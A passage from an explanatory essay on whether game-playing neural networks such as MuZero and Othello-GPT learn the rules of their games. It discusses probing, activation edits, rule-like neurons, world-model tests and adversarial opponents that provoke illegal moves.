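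The researchers also decoded the positions in one of the program's Gomoku searches. One branch of the search put a stone on an occupied point. Another continued after Black had won, and White then also made five in a row. The decoded boards became blurry in these positions, but White's late five did not change the estimate that Black was winning. In a larger set of games, the estimates of the result stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

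Errors in the hidden states did less harm than one might expect. The search averages its estimates over many imagined positions. In Go, some estimates were too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancelled out. In both board games the programs played better when they searched more.

Guei and colleagues conclude that in board games the dynamics function "effectively learns the game rules". Their evidence supports this better for some rules than for others. Following the moves of real games tests whether the function has learned how a legal move changes the board, but not whether it has learned which moves are legal. The stone on the occupied point suggests that the model as a whole didn't always exclude illegal moves.

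These results may not apply to the original MuZero, because the researchers trained the decoder together with the rest of the program, which encouraged the hidden state to keep information about the board. The versions with a decoder played slightly better than those without one, but that doesn't show that a MuZero trained without a decoder would keep this information. The networks were also much smaller than DeepMind's, and training used only 16 simulations per move.

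A study of other tasks suggests how an inaccurate model can still support good play. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero to balance a pole, land a simulated spacecraft and play the video game Breakout. The model predicted the results of MuZero's usual behaviour better than those of different behaviour. Because the move probabilities steer the search towards actions MuZero usually takes, the search mostly uses the model where it is more accurate. If the same is true in chess, the model may be least reliable after moves that MuZero would hardly ever make, including illegal ones, but He and colleagues did not test this in a board game.

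### The network and its mask

AlphaZero and MuZero both pass the avoidance test as complete programs, because the mask would keep their moves legal even if their networks had learned nothing. It is less clear whether MuZero's network would pass without the mask. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that the network "rapidly learns not to predict actions that never occur" in its training games, which is why the search doesn't need a mask at later positions. But they don't report how often the network's preferred move would be illegal without the mask.

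The network also learned to avoid illegal moves with the help of the mask, which kept them out of the training games. Ryle's second boy learned partly by having moves rejected, whereas MuZero had to learn from the absence of illegal moves, and bad moves were also rare in its games. This affects the repertoire test too, because if an unusual kind of legal move never came up in training, the network might treat it much like an illegal one, even though the mask allows it. An experimenter could check by setting up positions in which, say, promoting a pawn to a knight is the only way to win.

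Neither program passes the protest test, because neither has an output for objecting to a move. AlphaZero's simulator has the necessary information, because it can list the opponent's legal moves. MuZero's network could at most assign a very low probability to an opponent's move, and a legality test based on that probability might also reject blunders. Because the training games include some exploratory moves, the network may give weak legal moves slightly higher probabilities than illegal ones. Someone could measure whether the difference is large enough to be useful.

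Whether MuZero knows how to avoid illegal moves therefore depends on what counts as MuZero. One could credit the ability to the complete system, as some critics of John Searle's Chinese room credit the understanding of Chinese to the whole room. People still say that someone can play chess even if one part of her brain couldn't do it alone. But a child who plays on a website that blocks illegal moves will make only legal moves there whether or not she knows the rules, so a teacher who wanted to find out if she had learned them would give her an ordinary board.

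The mask in MuZero seems more like the website. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it as information that the program gets by querying its environment, so it is outside the player. MuZero also doesn't use it to plan beyond the first move. AlphaZero's simulator is harder to separate from the player, because the search uses it to work out the consequences of every move it considers, and AlphaZero couldn't plan without it. So it is reasonable to say that AlphaZero as a whole can play by the rules, although its network alone may not be able to.

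People who say that MuZero taught itself chess and makes only legal moves are therefore talking about two different things. The network did most of the learning, but it takes both the network and its mask to guarantee legal moves. The guarantee also covers only the moves that MuZero plays. If its search rejects a good move because of an illegal reply, the game record will show a legal but inferior move, with no sign that the program got the rules wrong.

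## What networks trained on lists of moves represent

MuZero's network receives the position on the board, and a mask keeps the program's moves legal. Othello-GPT has neither and receives only a list of moves, so anything it has learned about the board or the rules must come from such lists. Researchers have examined its internal activity more closely than that of almost any other game-playing network.

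### A network that never sees the board

Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on an eight-by-eight board. Two discs of each colour start in the centre, and Black moves first. A player places a disc on an empty square so that it flanks one or more of the opponent's discs, which means that they lie in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The line can be a row, a column or a diagonal. The flanked discs turn over and change colour. A player who can't flank anything misses a turn. The game ends when neither player can move, after at most 60 moves, and whoever has more discs wins. Unlike in chess, the legal moves depend only on the board and on whose turn it is.

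In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one version of Othello-GPT on championship games, from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million synthetic games. A program generated the synthetic games by choosing legal moves at random, so they contain no strategy. The network has eight layers, and its input is a list of squares, such as C5 or D6. It represents each square as a list of 512 numbers that start out random. Nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4, that there are two colours of disc, or that discs turn over.

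Li and colleagues gave the network the beginnings of games that were not in its training data and checked whether the move it rated most probable was legal. The network chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time when trained on synthetic games, 5.17% when trained on championship games, and 93.29% when untrained.

An error rate of 0.01% is about one illegal choice in every 170 full games. The network makes illegal moves more often when it picks moves at random according to its own probabilities. In *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), a network trained on synthetic games played both sides in this way, and 115 of its 1,000 games contained an illegal move.

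The network could have done well by memorising games. To test this, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves, and trained a new network on 20 million games with other first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on sequences it had never seen, so it can't have relied on memorising complete games. It could still have memorised smaller patterns. For example, a diagonal line of three discs near a corner can arise after any opening, so the network could have learned how to handle it from the games that remained.

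### Reading the board from the network

Li and colleagues then used probes to look for the board in the network's activity. To train a probe for one square, they ran the network on the beginnings of many games and recorded the 512 numbers that one layer produced after the latest move. They paired these numbers with what was actually on the square, which ordinary code can work out from the moves. They trained the probe on four fifths of the pairs to classify the square as black, white or empty, and tested it on the rest.

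They tried two kinds of probe. A linear probe multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a weight and adds up the products. It does this once for each possible answer, with different weights, and chooses the answer with the highest total. A nonlinear probe has an additional layer, which lets it pick up more complicated relationships. The table gives each probe's error rate in the layer where it did best:

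| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Even an untrained network, with random weights, preserves some information about earlier moves, and a powerful enough probe might learn to work out the board from that information by itself. Its success would then reveal more about the probe than about the network. But the same nonlinear probe was wrong about a quarter of the time on the untrained network, so training must have made the board much easier to read.

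Even a perfect probe can't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. A mechanic can judge an engine's speed from its noise, even though the noise doesn't turn the wheels. A network's activity could likewise carry information about the board as a by-product of some other calculation, and the layers that choose the move might not use it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, describe this as an inherent problem with probing, which finds correlations and not causes. The problem also arises in practice, since Balogh and Jelasity found that the board their probes read from chess models had little to do with the moves those models predicted.

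### Changing the board inside the network

An intervention tests whether the network uses this information. Suppose the probe indicates a white disc on E6 after a series of moves. In such a case, Li and colleagues edited the network's activity until the probe indicated a black disc, without changing the list of moves the network had received. They then let the network finish its calculation and checked which moves it predicted. If the predictions changed to match a board with a black disc on E6, the network must have been using something that the edit had altered.

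They made the edit in small steps. Let x be the activity in one layer, B′ the altered board, and L a measure of how far the probe's reading of x is from B′. Each step moves x in the direction that reduces L fastest, by an amount that depends on a constant α:

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

Li and colleagues repeated the edit in each layer from a chosen one onwards. Editing a single layer wasn't enough, because later layers also use information from before the edit.

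They tested this on 1,000 positions. If the altered board had, say, nine legal moves, they took the network's nine most probable moves and counted the illegal ones among them, plus the legal ones that were missing. This count averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means the edited network listed about one illegal move in every 17 positions.

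Another 1,000 cases used altered boards that no legal game can reach. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is harder to explain away than the one for ordinary boards, because the training data can't have included a game that passed through such a position, so the network had no recorded game to match. An edit that merely disrupted the calculation would also have been very unlikely to produce the legal moves for a board the experimenters chose.

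Li and colleagues also used the method to find which squares a prediction depends on. They altered the squares one at a time and measured how much the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random legal games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal, namely the flanked discs and the disc at the far end of the line. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered as well, as one would expect if it was predicting moves experts like and not just legal ones.

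### "Mine" and "yours"

The failure of the linear probes suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda's write-up of a personal project, gives a simpler explanation. Li and colleagues had trained the probes to classify each disc as black or white. The network instead codes each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move, so a black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine this code with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do because it only computes a weighted sum.

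When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to sort squares into mine, yours and empty, accuracy rose from 90.9% in the earliest layer to 99.6% in a late one. Earlier linear probes that sorted squares into black, white and empty had never scored much above 75%.

The new probes also made interventions much simpler. A linear probe's weights for "mine" define a direction in the space of possible activity, so one can change a disc from yours to mine by adding a multiple of that direction, p, at each layer:

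x′ = x + α · p

This single addition reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the step-by-step method. Erasing a disc from the network's board worked better, averaging 0.02 errors.

Coding discs as "mine" or "yours", rather than black or white, suits Othello because the rules are the same for both players. A network can use one method to recognise the opponent's discs between those of the player to move, whereas it would otherwise need separate methods for white discs between black ones and black discs between white ones.

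The board doesn't account for everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer in which the probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest in which the most probable moves were all legal. From about the thirtieth move, the legal moves sometimes came first, and more often as the game went on, which shouldn't happen if the network always works out the moves from the complete board. One possible reason is that most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a rough shortcut often gives the right answer. Yet edits to the board still worked in the second half of the game, with an average of 0.112 errors against 1.988 without an edit. The network seems to use both the board and some quicker method.

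### Other networks

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models of different designs, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of synthetic games, all seven chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 games, their error rates ranged from about a third to over three quarters, and with two million they still ranged from 7.6% to 16.6%. These networks need far more examples than a person, who can learn the rules of Othello from a paragraph. Models first trained on ordinary text usually did no better than those trained from scratch, and often did worse.

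When the fully trained models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. The increase is surprisingly large because predicting the second move is the same task as predicting the first, with one more move on the list.

Yuan and Søgaard also had doubts about probes, which can pick up accidental correlations and don't reveal how a network arranges information as a whole. They compared the models directly, by looking for a mapping that would turn one model's activity into another's for the same games. The mapped activity was very similar, and they consider this stronger evidence than earlier work had given that such models learn the layout of the board. It does make it unlikely that the result is a quirk of one network. But the interventions seem to be better evidence on whether networks use a representation of the board to choose moves, since networks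 given the same lists of moves could resemble each other for many other reasons.

### Representing the board and representing the rules

A diagram in a chess column shows where the pieces stand, but a reader who had never played couldn't learn from it how they move. A network could likewise have an accurate record of the board and still lack the rules, or apply the wrong ones. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, give definitions that help to keep the two apart. They treat a game as three things:

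g = (B₀, V, U)

B₀ is the starting board. V, the validation rule, takes a board and returns the legal moves. U, the update rule, takes a board and a move and returns the next board. To find the legal moves after any series of moves, one starts from B₀, applies U once for each move, and applies V to the result. The probes described so far test for the board, which changes with every move, rather than for the rules V and U, which stay the same.

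The interventions provide some evidence about V. When the experimenters changed the board, the network predicted roughly the moves that V returns for the changed board, even if no game could reach that board. Its later layers must therefore compute something close to V. In Cummins's terms, the network would be executing the rule, or something near it, but not yet representing it.

The network can't be executing U by updating the board after each move, because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, it would need a layer for every move in the game, up to 60, and it has eight. It has to reconstruct the current board from the whole list in a few steps. They found that the network's activity records which discs the latest move turned over, and that editing this record changes the predicted moves. They did not find how the network computes the record.

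Chawla and colleagues studied what a network does when the same list of moves could belong to different games. They invented variants of Othello and trained networks on mixtures of two games, with 20 million records of each. One variant, NoMidFlip, has the same B₀ and V as Othello, but a move turns over only the two outermost discs in a flanked line, so if a player flanks three discs, the middle one keeps its colour. In another, DelFlank, the starting position is different, a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs, and flanked discs are removed from the board.

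The mixed networks predicted legal moves almost as well as networks trained on a single game, and they represented the board in much the same way in both games. Chawla and colleagues used a direction that a probe had learned from one game to edit the networks' representation of the board during the other. This had nearly the same effect as using the probe trained on the game being played, so the representation of "mine" and "yours" isn't specific to one set of rules.

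A game of NoMidFlip can look exactly like ordinary Othello for many moves, even though the two sets of rules already give different boards. In the network trained on both games, a small group of components in the middle layers handled these cases, producing a signal mainly for the squares on which the two boards differed. Chawla and colleagues edited this signal before any move had settled which game it was, and measured how the network divided its probability among the moves legal in only one of the games. Ordinary Othello's share was normally 48%, and the edit could raise it to 68% or lower it to 1%. A similar edit to a neighbouring component had no effect. Switching the group off raised the probability the network gave to moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.01% to 1.15%.

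These networks partly meet Cummins's condition about evidence, because the moves so far affect which rules their predictions fit. But each network can switch only between the two games in its training data. A person who saw an unfamiliar move might consider a rule they had never met, which the network could not do. Chawla and colleagues also tested only one network design and only equal mixtures of two games. V is the same in NoMidFlip and Othello, so the components determine only which of two boards to use, and the network can find legal moves on either board in the same way.

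The network behaved differently with DelFlank, which has a different V. A game that is still legal in both Othello and DelFlank after about twelve moves is almost certainly ordinary Othello, because random DelFlank games hardly ever stay legal in Othello for that long. In these games, the probes read the Othello board correctly about 99% of the time and the DelFlank board only 67% of the time. The network had apparently settled on Othello and stopped tracking the DelFlank board. Edits in the second and third layers could push it back towards DelFlank, but edits in the fifth, which had worked for NoMidFlip, had almost no effect.

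### Rules for particular squares

To find out how the network calculates legal moves, researchers have examined its neurons. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, which produces one number for each input. Othello-GPT has 2,048 in each layer, apart from the components that carry information from one move in the list to another. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe one that Lin and colleagues had traced in 2024. This neuron, in an early layer, acts roughly according to the following rule:

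If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".

A4 is on the edge of the board, and B4, C4 and D4 continue in a straight line from it. A disc played on A4 when B4 and C4 are full has often flanked them, with D4 at the far end, and then B4, C4 and D4 all belong to the player who has just moved. But the rule doesn't check the colours. If A4 was legal because of another line, the discs on B4 and C4 may not have changed, and other neurons have to correct the mistake. The rule also covers only this line, so the network needs something else for the corresponding line one file along.

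Lin and colleagues found neurons, mostly in later layers, that recognised arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. They concluded that the network had probably learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules of thumb that together give nearly the right answer, but they couldn't rule out that it also contained a single compact procedure.

Singh and colleagues automated the search by training a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, for each neuron to predict its activity from the state of the board, the latest move and the discs that move had turned over. They limited each tree to four questions in a row. If a short tree predicts a neuron's activity well, one can read from it a rule for when the neuron is active, such as "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine". (They number the squares in each row from 0.) This rule describes a diagonal on which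 a disc at C0 would flank the one at D1.

In the layer Singh and colleagues number 5, where such rules were most common, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The others may depend on longer conditions than a short tree can express, or may work only in combination. The trees capture most of what the well-described neurons contribute. When the researchers replaced those neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but when they removed the neurons altogether, its accuracy fell sharply.

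The researchers also tested individual rules. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two arrangements of three squares that would each make a move there legal, for example one along a diagonal and another along a row. They switched off the neurons whose trees matched the first arrangement, then compared positions in which only that arrangement made the move legal with positions in which only the other did.

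Outside the central sixteen squares, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with the first arrangement, but in only 8% of those with the other. It fell below a hundredth in 7.7% and 0.76% respectively. Including squares near the centre, where the neurons' functions seem to overlap more, made the differences smaller.

These results show that the network uses partly separate mechanisms for different ways of making the same move legal. Even after the damage, however, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of positions with the first arrangement, and illegal moves rarely became more probable than legal ones. Singh and colleagues infer that the network also predicts moves in other ways that their method misses. They mention separate work on circuits that track changes of ownership across the board and don't follow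 rules of this kind.

### Signs of an illegal move

Cao and colleagues looked at what happens in the network after an illegal move. They divided illegal moves into three classes: putting a disc on an occupied square, putting one on an empty square without flanking any discs, and making a move that would be legal only if it were the opponent's turn.

They took positions from legal games and replaced the next move with an illegal one from each class. They then fed the network this move, recorded its activity, and trained linear probes on that activity to classify the move. A probe trained to separate legal from illegal moves was right 89% of the time. Its AUROC, the probability that it rated an illegal move as more suspicious than a legal one, was 0.94, where guessing would give 0.5. A probe that also had to identify the class of violation was right 78% of the time and had the most trouble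 with occupied squares.

They also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activity shifts from one move to the next and compares that shift with the usual one at that stage of a legal game. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, it scored about 0.68 overall, with 0.76 for moves that flank nothing and 0.60 for occupied squares. The overall score rose to about 0.75 when they first passed the activity through a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses it using a much larger set of features, few of them active at once. That is better than chance but not good enough to judge whether moves are legal. With the threshold that worked best on the network's ordinary activity, the detector wrongly flagged 37% of the legal moves used as a comparison.

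The probes may be detecting something other than violations of the rules, because the network's training data contained no illegal moves and so nothing in it would have led the network to develop a signal for them. For example, a move that flanks nothing turns over no discs, and the network's activity is known to encode which discs have turned over. A probe could use this information to identify two of the three classes. A placement on an occupied square might have less effect on the network's activity, which would fit the lower scores for that class.

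Cao and colleagues leave causal claims to future work. They haven't tested whether pushing the activity towards one of these directions would make the network break the corresponding rule. Until someone does, researchers can read the directions but don't know whether the network uses them, as was the case with the board before the interventions.

Like MuZero, Othello-GPT has no output for objecting to an illegal move. It may be easier to add one by checking how much probability the network assigned to the opponent's move beforehand than by reading its activity afterwards. This should work better than with MuZero, because a network trained on random legal games learns to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves, including blunders, and to give almost none to illegal ones. The programmer would still have to set the threshold and supply the rule that a move below it calls for an objection.

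### One rule or many fragments

Davies's criterion for tacit knowledge requires all the cases that a rule covers to have a common cause. There is quite good evidence of a common cause for the board. Editing the network's representation of one disc changes its predictions for the various moves that depend on that disc, so those predictions seem to come from a common state.

Whether Othello-GPT represents the flanking rule depends on how generally the rule is stated. Each flanking arrangement consists of an empty square, a direction, and a number of opposing discs followed by one of the player's own. There are 960 such arrangements for the 60 playable squares. Someone who learns the rule from a paragraph learns one condition that covers them all. If Othello-GPT used a single condition, damaging the component that applies it should affect all 960 arrangements together. Singh and colleagues instead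 found neurons whose removal mainly affects one arrangement for one square. In this respect, the network is more like the knight program that uses a table than the one that reads the rule.

The fragments are larger than the entries in Block's chess table, though. A neuron that responds to a certain diagonal does so regardless of the rest of the board or how the game got there, so it is a common factor for an immense number of positions. Because the network codes discs as "mine" and "yours", the same neuron works for both Black and White. The network thus seems to have captured the fact that the rule is the same for both players, but no one has shown that it has captured the fact that the rule is the same all over the board. Davies could credit it with tacit knowledge of many narrow rules, such as when a particular diagonal allows a move on a particular square. Rules of thumb like the one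 about A4 fit his account less well, since they aren't always true.

The fragments may reflect the network's architecture. Othello-GPT has only eight layers and must check every square at once, so a person who set its weights by hand might also have to build a separate detector for each place on the board, even if she had a single rule in mind. But her rule would then be a fact about how the network was made, like offsets that a program uses to fill in a table and then deletes. The finished network would still lack the common cause. Fragmentation also doesn't explain the errors, since a complete set of 960 correct detectors would never allow an illegal move.

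The evidence doesn't exclude a more general component. More than half of the neurons in the layer that suits the method best have no short description, and the ablations had incomplete effects, which shows that something else contributes. Evans's idea of looking at how a speaker learns suggests a better test than withholding an opening. An experimenter could remove from the training data every game in which a particular diagonal makes a move on a particular square legal, but keep games where the same thing happens elsewhere on the board. A network with a single rule for flanking should allow the missing move the first time the diagonal came up, while a network that had only learned the fragments one by one would have no basis for treating the move as legal.

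## What illegal moves show about a program's competence

A conventional chess engine with a correct move generator makes only legal moves, because it has no others to choose from. If the generator has a bug, the engine may make the same kind of illegal move whenever the relevant situation comes up. Programmers look for such bugs by counting positions. A correct generator finds 20 after White's first move and 400 after Black's reply, so a different total reveals a mistake. Correct totals do not rule out a bug that affects only positions deeper in the game.

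A sequence model without a mask can choose an illegal move, so its legal play is measured as a rate. Balogh and Jelasity tested their 24 chess models on 10,000 games outside the training data. Models trained on the largest collections chose a legal move between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time, and those trained on the smallest between 94.65% and 96.71%. A player makes about 40 moves in a typical game. If errors are independent, a model makes an illegal move in about one game in 10 at the 99.75% rate and one game in 125 at the 99.98% rate. Even the best of these models would be very unlikely to play a thousand games without an illegal move.

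### Slips and mistaken rules

People who know a rule sometimes break it. In the 1960s Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, her knowledge of the language, from her performance, what she says and understands. Performance also depends on things like memory and attention. Most English speakers can't make sense of "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" when they first hear it, because it overloads their memory. They do know the grammar, since with a pencil and some time they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died.

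Two chess players might make the same illegal move, castling while in check, for different reasons. One makes a slip because she is short of time and overlooks the check, and she takes the move back as soon as her opponent points it out. The other has learned a different rule. He believes that castling is a legal way to escape from check, so he does it whenever it seems useful, however much time he has, and he is ready to argue about it.

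This distinction is easy to abuse, since anyone can defend a claim to competence by calling every error a slip. Anyone who calls an error a slip should be able to say what interfered and show that performance improves without it. For a network, one possible source of interference is the random choice of moves, which an experimenter can remove by always taking the most probable move. Balogh and Jelasity did so in their main tests, and every model still made illegal moves.

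There is also a possibility that the two castling players don't illustrate. Othello-GPT seems to rely on many rules for particular squares. If such rules don't quite fit together, a network could make an illegal move where they leave a gap, although nothing interfered and nobody could state a different rule that it was following. (As Kripke's sceptic would point out, some rule or other fits any set of errors. What matters in practice is whether a fairly simple rule predicts them in advance.)

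### Two records of the same position

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, devised tests for faults that a count of legal moves can miss. They used an idea from the theory of automata, which are abstract machines that pass from state to state as they read a list of symbols. Let L(s) be the set of all sequences of moves that may legally follow the game record s. The Myhill-Nerode theorem then implies the following:

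- If s₁ and s₂ lead to the same state, L(s₁) = L(s₂).
- If s₁ and s₂ lead to different states, some sequence of moves belongs to L(s₁) or L(s₂) but not to both.

(States that no sequence could ever separate count as one state.)

Distinguishing two states may take a long sequence of moves. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a simplified Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no information about the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

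The researchers turned the theorem into two measures, compression and distinction. To measure compression, they take two records that lead to the same board and sample 30 continuations that the network allows after one of them, meaning that it gives every move in the continuation a probability above 1%. The network fails on that pair if it disallows any of these continuations after the other record. To measure distinction, they take records that lead to different boards and look at the continuations that separate them. Precision is the share of the network's separating continuations that actually separate the boards, and recall is the share of the true separating continuations that are also among the network's.

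They applied these measures to the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained:

| Network | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 2% | 14% |
| Trained on championship games | 0% | 65% | 27% |
| Trained on random legal games | 98% | 99% | 100% |

The championship network's score of zero probably exaggerates its ignorance of the rules. The network learned to predict what experts play, so it may give a legal but weak move a probability below 1%. If a move's probability is 1.1% after one record and 0.9% after the other, the network fails, even if it never favours an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity also criticize the 1% threshold as ad hoc.

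A second experiment avoids this problem by checking only whether the network's moves are legal. As the network generated a game, the researchers sometimes replaced its move with another legal one chosen at random. Without replacements, all the championship network's games were legal. With a 1% chance of replacement per move, 66% of games were legal, and with a 10% chance, only 5% were. At the 1% rate, a 60-move game has about a 55% chance of containing no replacements, so only about a quarter of the games with a replacement can have stayed legal. The network trained on random games produced at least 96% legal games at every rate, even when the replacement was the legal move it rated least likely.

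Vafa and colleagues also directly compared slips with a faulty grasp of the rules, though with streets instead of games. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for journeys through Manhattan, and nearly all the turns the networks predicted were possible. They then reconstructed the street map implied by a network's directions, which contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. For comparison, they added random errors to correct directions at the same rate and reconstructed a map from those. This map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not like occasional slips by someone with the right map. This is the right kind of test, but it is less decisive than it looks because people's slips aren't purely random.

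### Boards with the same legal moves

The Othello network trained on random games did well on all these tests. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead examined what networks trained on Othello games rely on when learning a new task from a few examples.

The researchers randomly labelled each board 0 or 1. They trained a network a little further on 100 game records, each paired with the label of the board it reached, and then had it label other records. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. There is no right answer for a board that the network hasn't seen labelled. But if the network treats a record as a way of reaching a board, it should give the same label to two records that reach the same board and, across the repetitions, often give different labels to records that reach different boards.

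A transformer trained to predict Othello moves ranked a legal move first 99.9% of the time, but the training had not made it more likely to generalise from the board. Transformers are the design behind Othello-GPT and most language models. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84.

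Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. To check, they compared pairs of different boards that had the same legal moves with pairs that had different ones. The transformer scored 0.46 for telling boards apart when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they were different. The other four network designs showed the same tendency. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to output the board itself. When a network got the board wrong, its answer often allowed exactly the same moves as the true board.

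This is good evidence that the network tends to group boards by their legal moves, but a score of 0.46 means that it still often distinguished boards with the same legal moves. Such boards may also resemble each other in other ways, which could account for part of the difference. The network can't have discarded everything else about the board, because two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones two turns later. The same study found that a pretrained transformer could learn to identify which player had more discs with 96% accuracy, against 75% for an untrained one. Yuan and Søgaard concluded from other evidence that such networks do learn the layout of the board. The two results are compatible if the networks contain this information but don't readily use it to learn a new task.

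### Opponents that look for illegal moves

Random detours only occasionally lead to the positions where a network is weakest. Balogh and Jelasity built opponents that look for those positions while playing only legal moves. They trained four models on each of six collections of games and tested the opponents on these models. Three of the collections contained between 500,000 and 10 million random legal games each. The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games between the Stockfish engine and various engines, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. For each collection, they trained two models to predict the move played and two to give every legal move equal probability. One model in each pair had a board probe attached during training.

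The strongest opponent plays White. Let M(b | s) be the probability that the model gives to move b after the record s. For each legal move a, the opponent calculates

f(a) = the largest value of M(b | sa) for any move b that is not in W(sa),

and plays the move with the highest f. In other words, it chooses the position in which some single illegal reply is most probable. Each test began with one of 1,000 openings from the model's own training data.

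A variant of this opponent, which adds up the probabilities of all the illegal replies it considers, succeeded in at least 91% of games against 20 of the 24 models. It succeeded in 42% to 66% of games against the other four, which had learned to predict the moves played in the Stockfish and Lichess games. A second set of 24 models, based on the LLaMA design, was about as vulnerable to the original opponent.

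The legal-move rate on test games predicted these results poorly. The model with the highest rate, 99.98%, was trained on Lichess games with the even spread as its target. It made an error in 91% of games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. A model trained on the same games to predict the move played had a lower legal-move rate, 99.85%, but made an error in only 11% of games against the random opponent.

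The main reason seems to be length. No game in the training data had more than 150 moves, counting both players' moves, and many models suddenly became very unreliable after that point, especially those trained on large collections with the even spread. Test games had the same limit, so the problem couldn't show up in the legal-move rate. Models that predicted expert moves may have avoided it partly by playing better and finishing their games sooner. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the models don't use an abstract, length-independent representation of the board. A more lenient explanation is that GPT-2, the design they used, has separate weights for each place in the list, and training never adjusted the weights for the later places. That would be a resource limit, a little like a speaker's limited memory, although extra time alone can overcome the speaker's limit but not the model's.

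The models that predicted the moves in the Lichess games look like the soundest, but they did much worse in unfamiliar positions. Balogh and Jelasity replaced the familiar openings with random legal ones, and the model without an attached probe failed in the following shares of games:

| Opponent | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 11% | 24% | 36% | 50% |
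| Strongest opponent | about 39% | 67% | 79% | 86% |

The length of the openings can't explain most of this, because the shortest random openings were only ten moves longer than the familiar ones. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a model trained on good games strongly tends towards familiar kinds of position. It makes few errors in those positions, and its tendency to choose good moves hides what it hasn't learned about the rules.

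The researchers also counted a failure when the model predicted that the game was over while legal moves remained, which is not an illegal move in the ordinary sense. Such predictions accounted for about half of the strongest opponent's successes against the model trained to predict moves on 10 million random games. They were clearly mistakes for that model, since none of its training games ended early, but this is less clear for models trained on Lichess games, 70% of which stopped before the rules ended them, usually because someone resigned. Models also had difficulty recognising real endings. The best one predicted the end after the final move, and nowhere earlier, in only 76% of finished games.

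### Correct boards and illegal moves

A program can make an illegal move because it has lost track of the board or because it has the rules wrong. Some errors point to one cause. For example, a model that moves a piece from an empty square has probably lost track of the board. Balogh and Jelasity found that two other kinds of error were consistently among the most common, and either cause could produce them. In one, the model chose a piece that had no legal move, for instance because it was blocked. The other was a mixed group that included jumping over pieces and castling illegally. Models trained on random games had most trouble with king moves, while those that predicted the moves in large collections of good games had most trouble with pawn moves.

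The board probes suggest that errors in the network's representation of the board often did not cause its illegal moves. When the researchers trained the probe together with a network on a large collection of games, the probe read practically every square correctly in test games, but the joint training made almost no difference to how often the network failed. They also built an opponent that steered towards positions where the probe made the most errors, but it was fairly weak at provoking illegal moves. Of the illegal moves it did provoke from models trained on the largest collections, only 2% to 19% would have been legal on the board that the probe read.

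They then calculated which direction of change in the activity of the network's last layer would most improve the board reading, and which would most improve the move prediction. The two directions were almost perpendicular in every model. So training can make the board easy to read without making the network use that reading to choose its moves.

Here the network has the right board and plays an illegal move, but the evidence is that its move prediction makes little use of the board the probe reads. That counts against calling this competence without matching performance, since competence is supposed to be what a speaker draws on when she speaks. The network may still use a board in an earlier layer, as Othello-GPT does, and have already chosen its move by the last layer. Testing this would require editing the board in the middle layers of these chess models and seeing whether the predicted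 moves change.

*CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) tested directly how well networks keep track of a chess game, by training them on 10 million Lichess games to report the complete position after every move, including castling rights, en passant and the move counters. An answer counted as correct only if all 75 items were right. On human games, results stopped improving much once networks had about 18 million weights, but on random legal games of the same length, differences between designs remained up to about 43 million, the largest size tested. Among the smaller networks, transformers did much worse than recurrent networks, which carry a running summary of the game from move to move.

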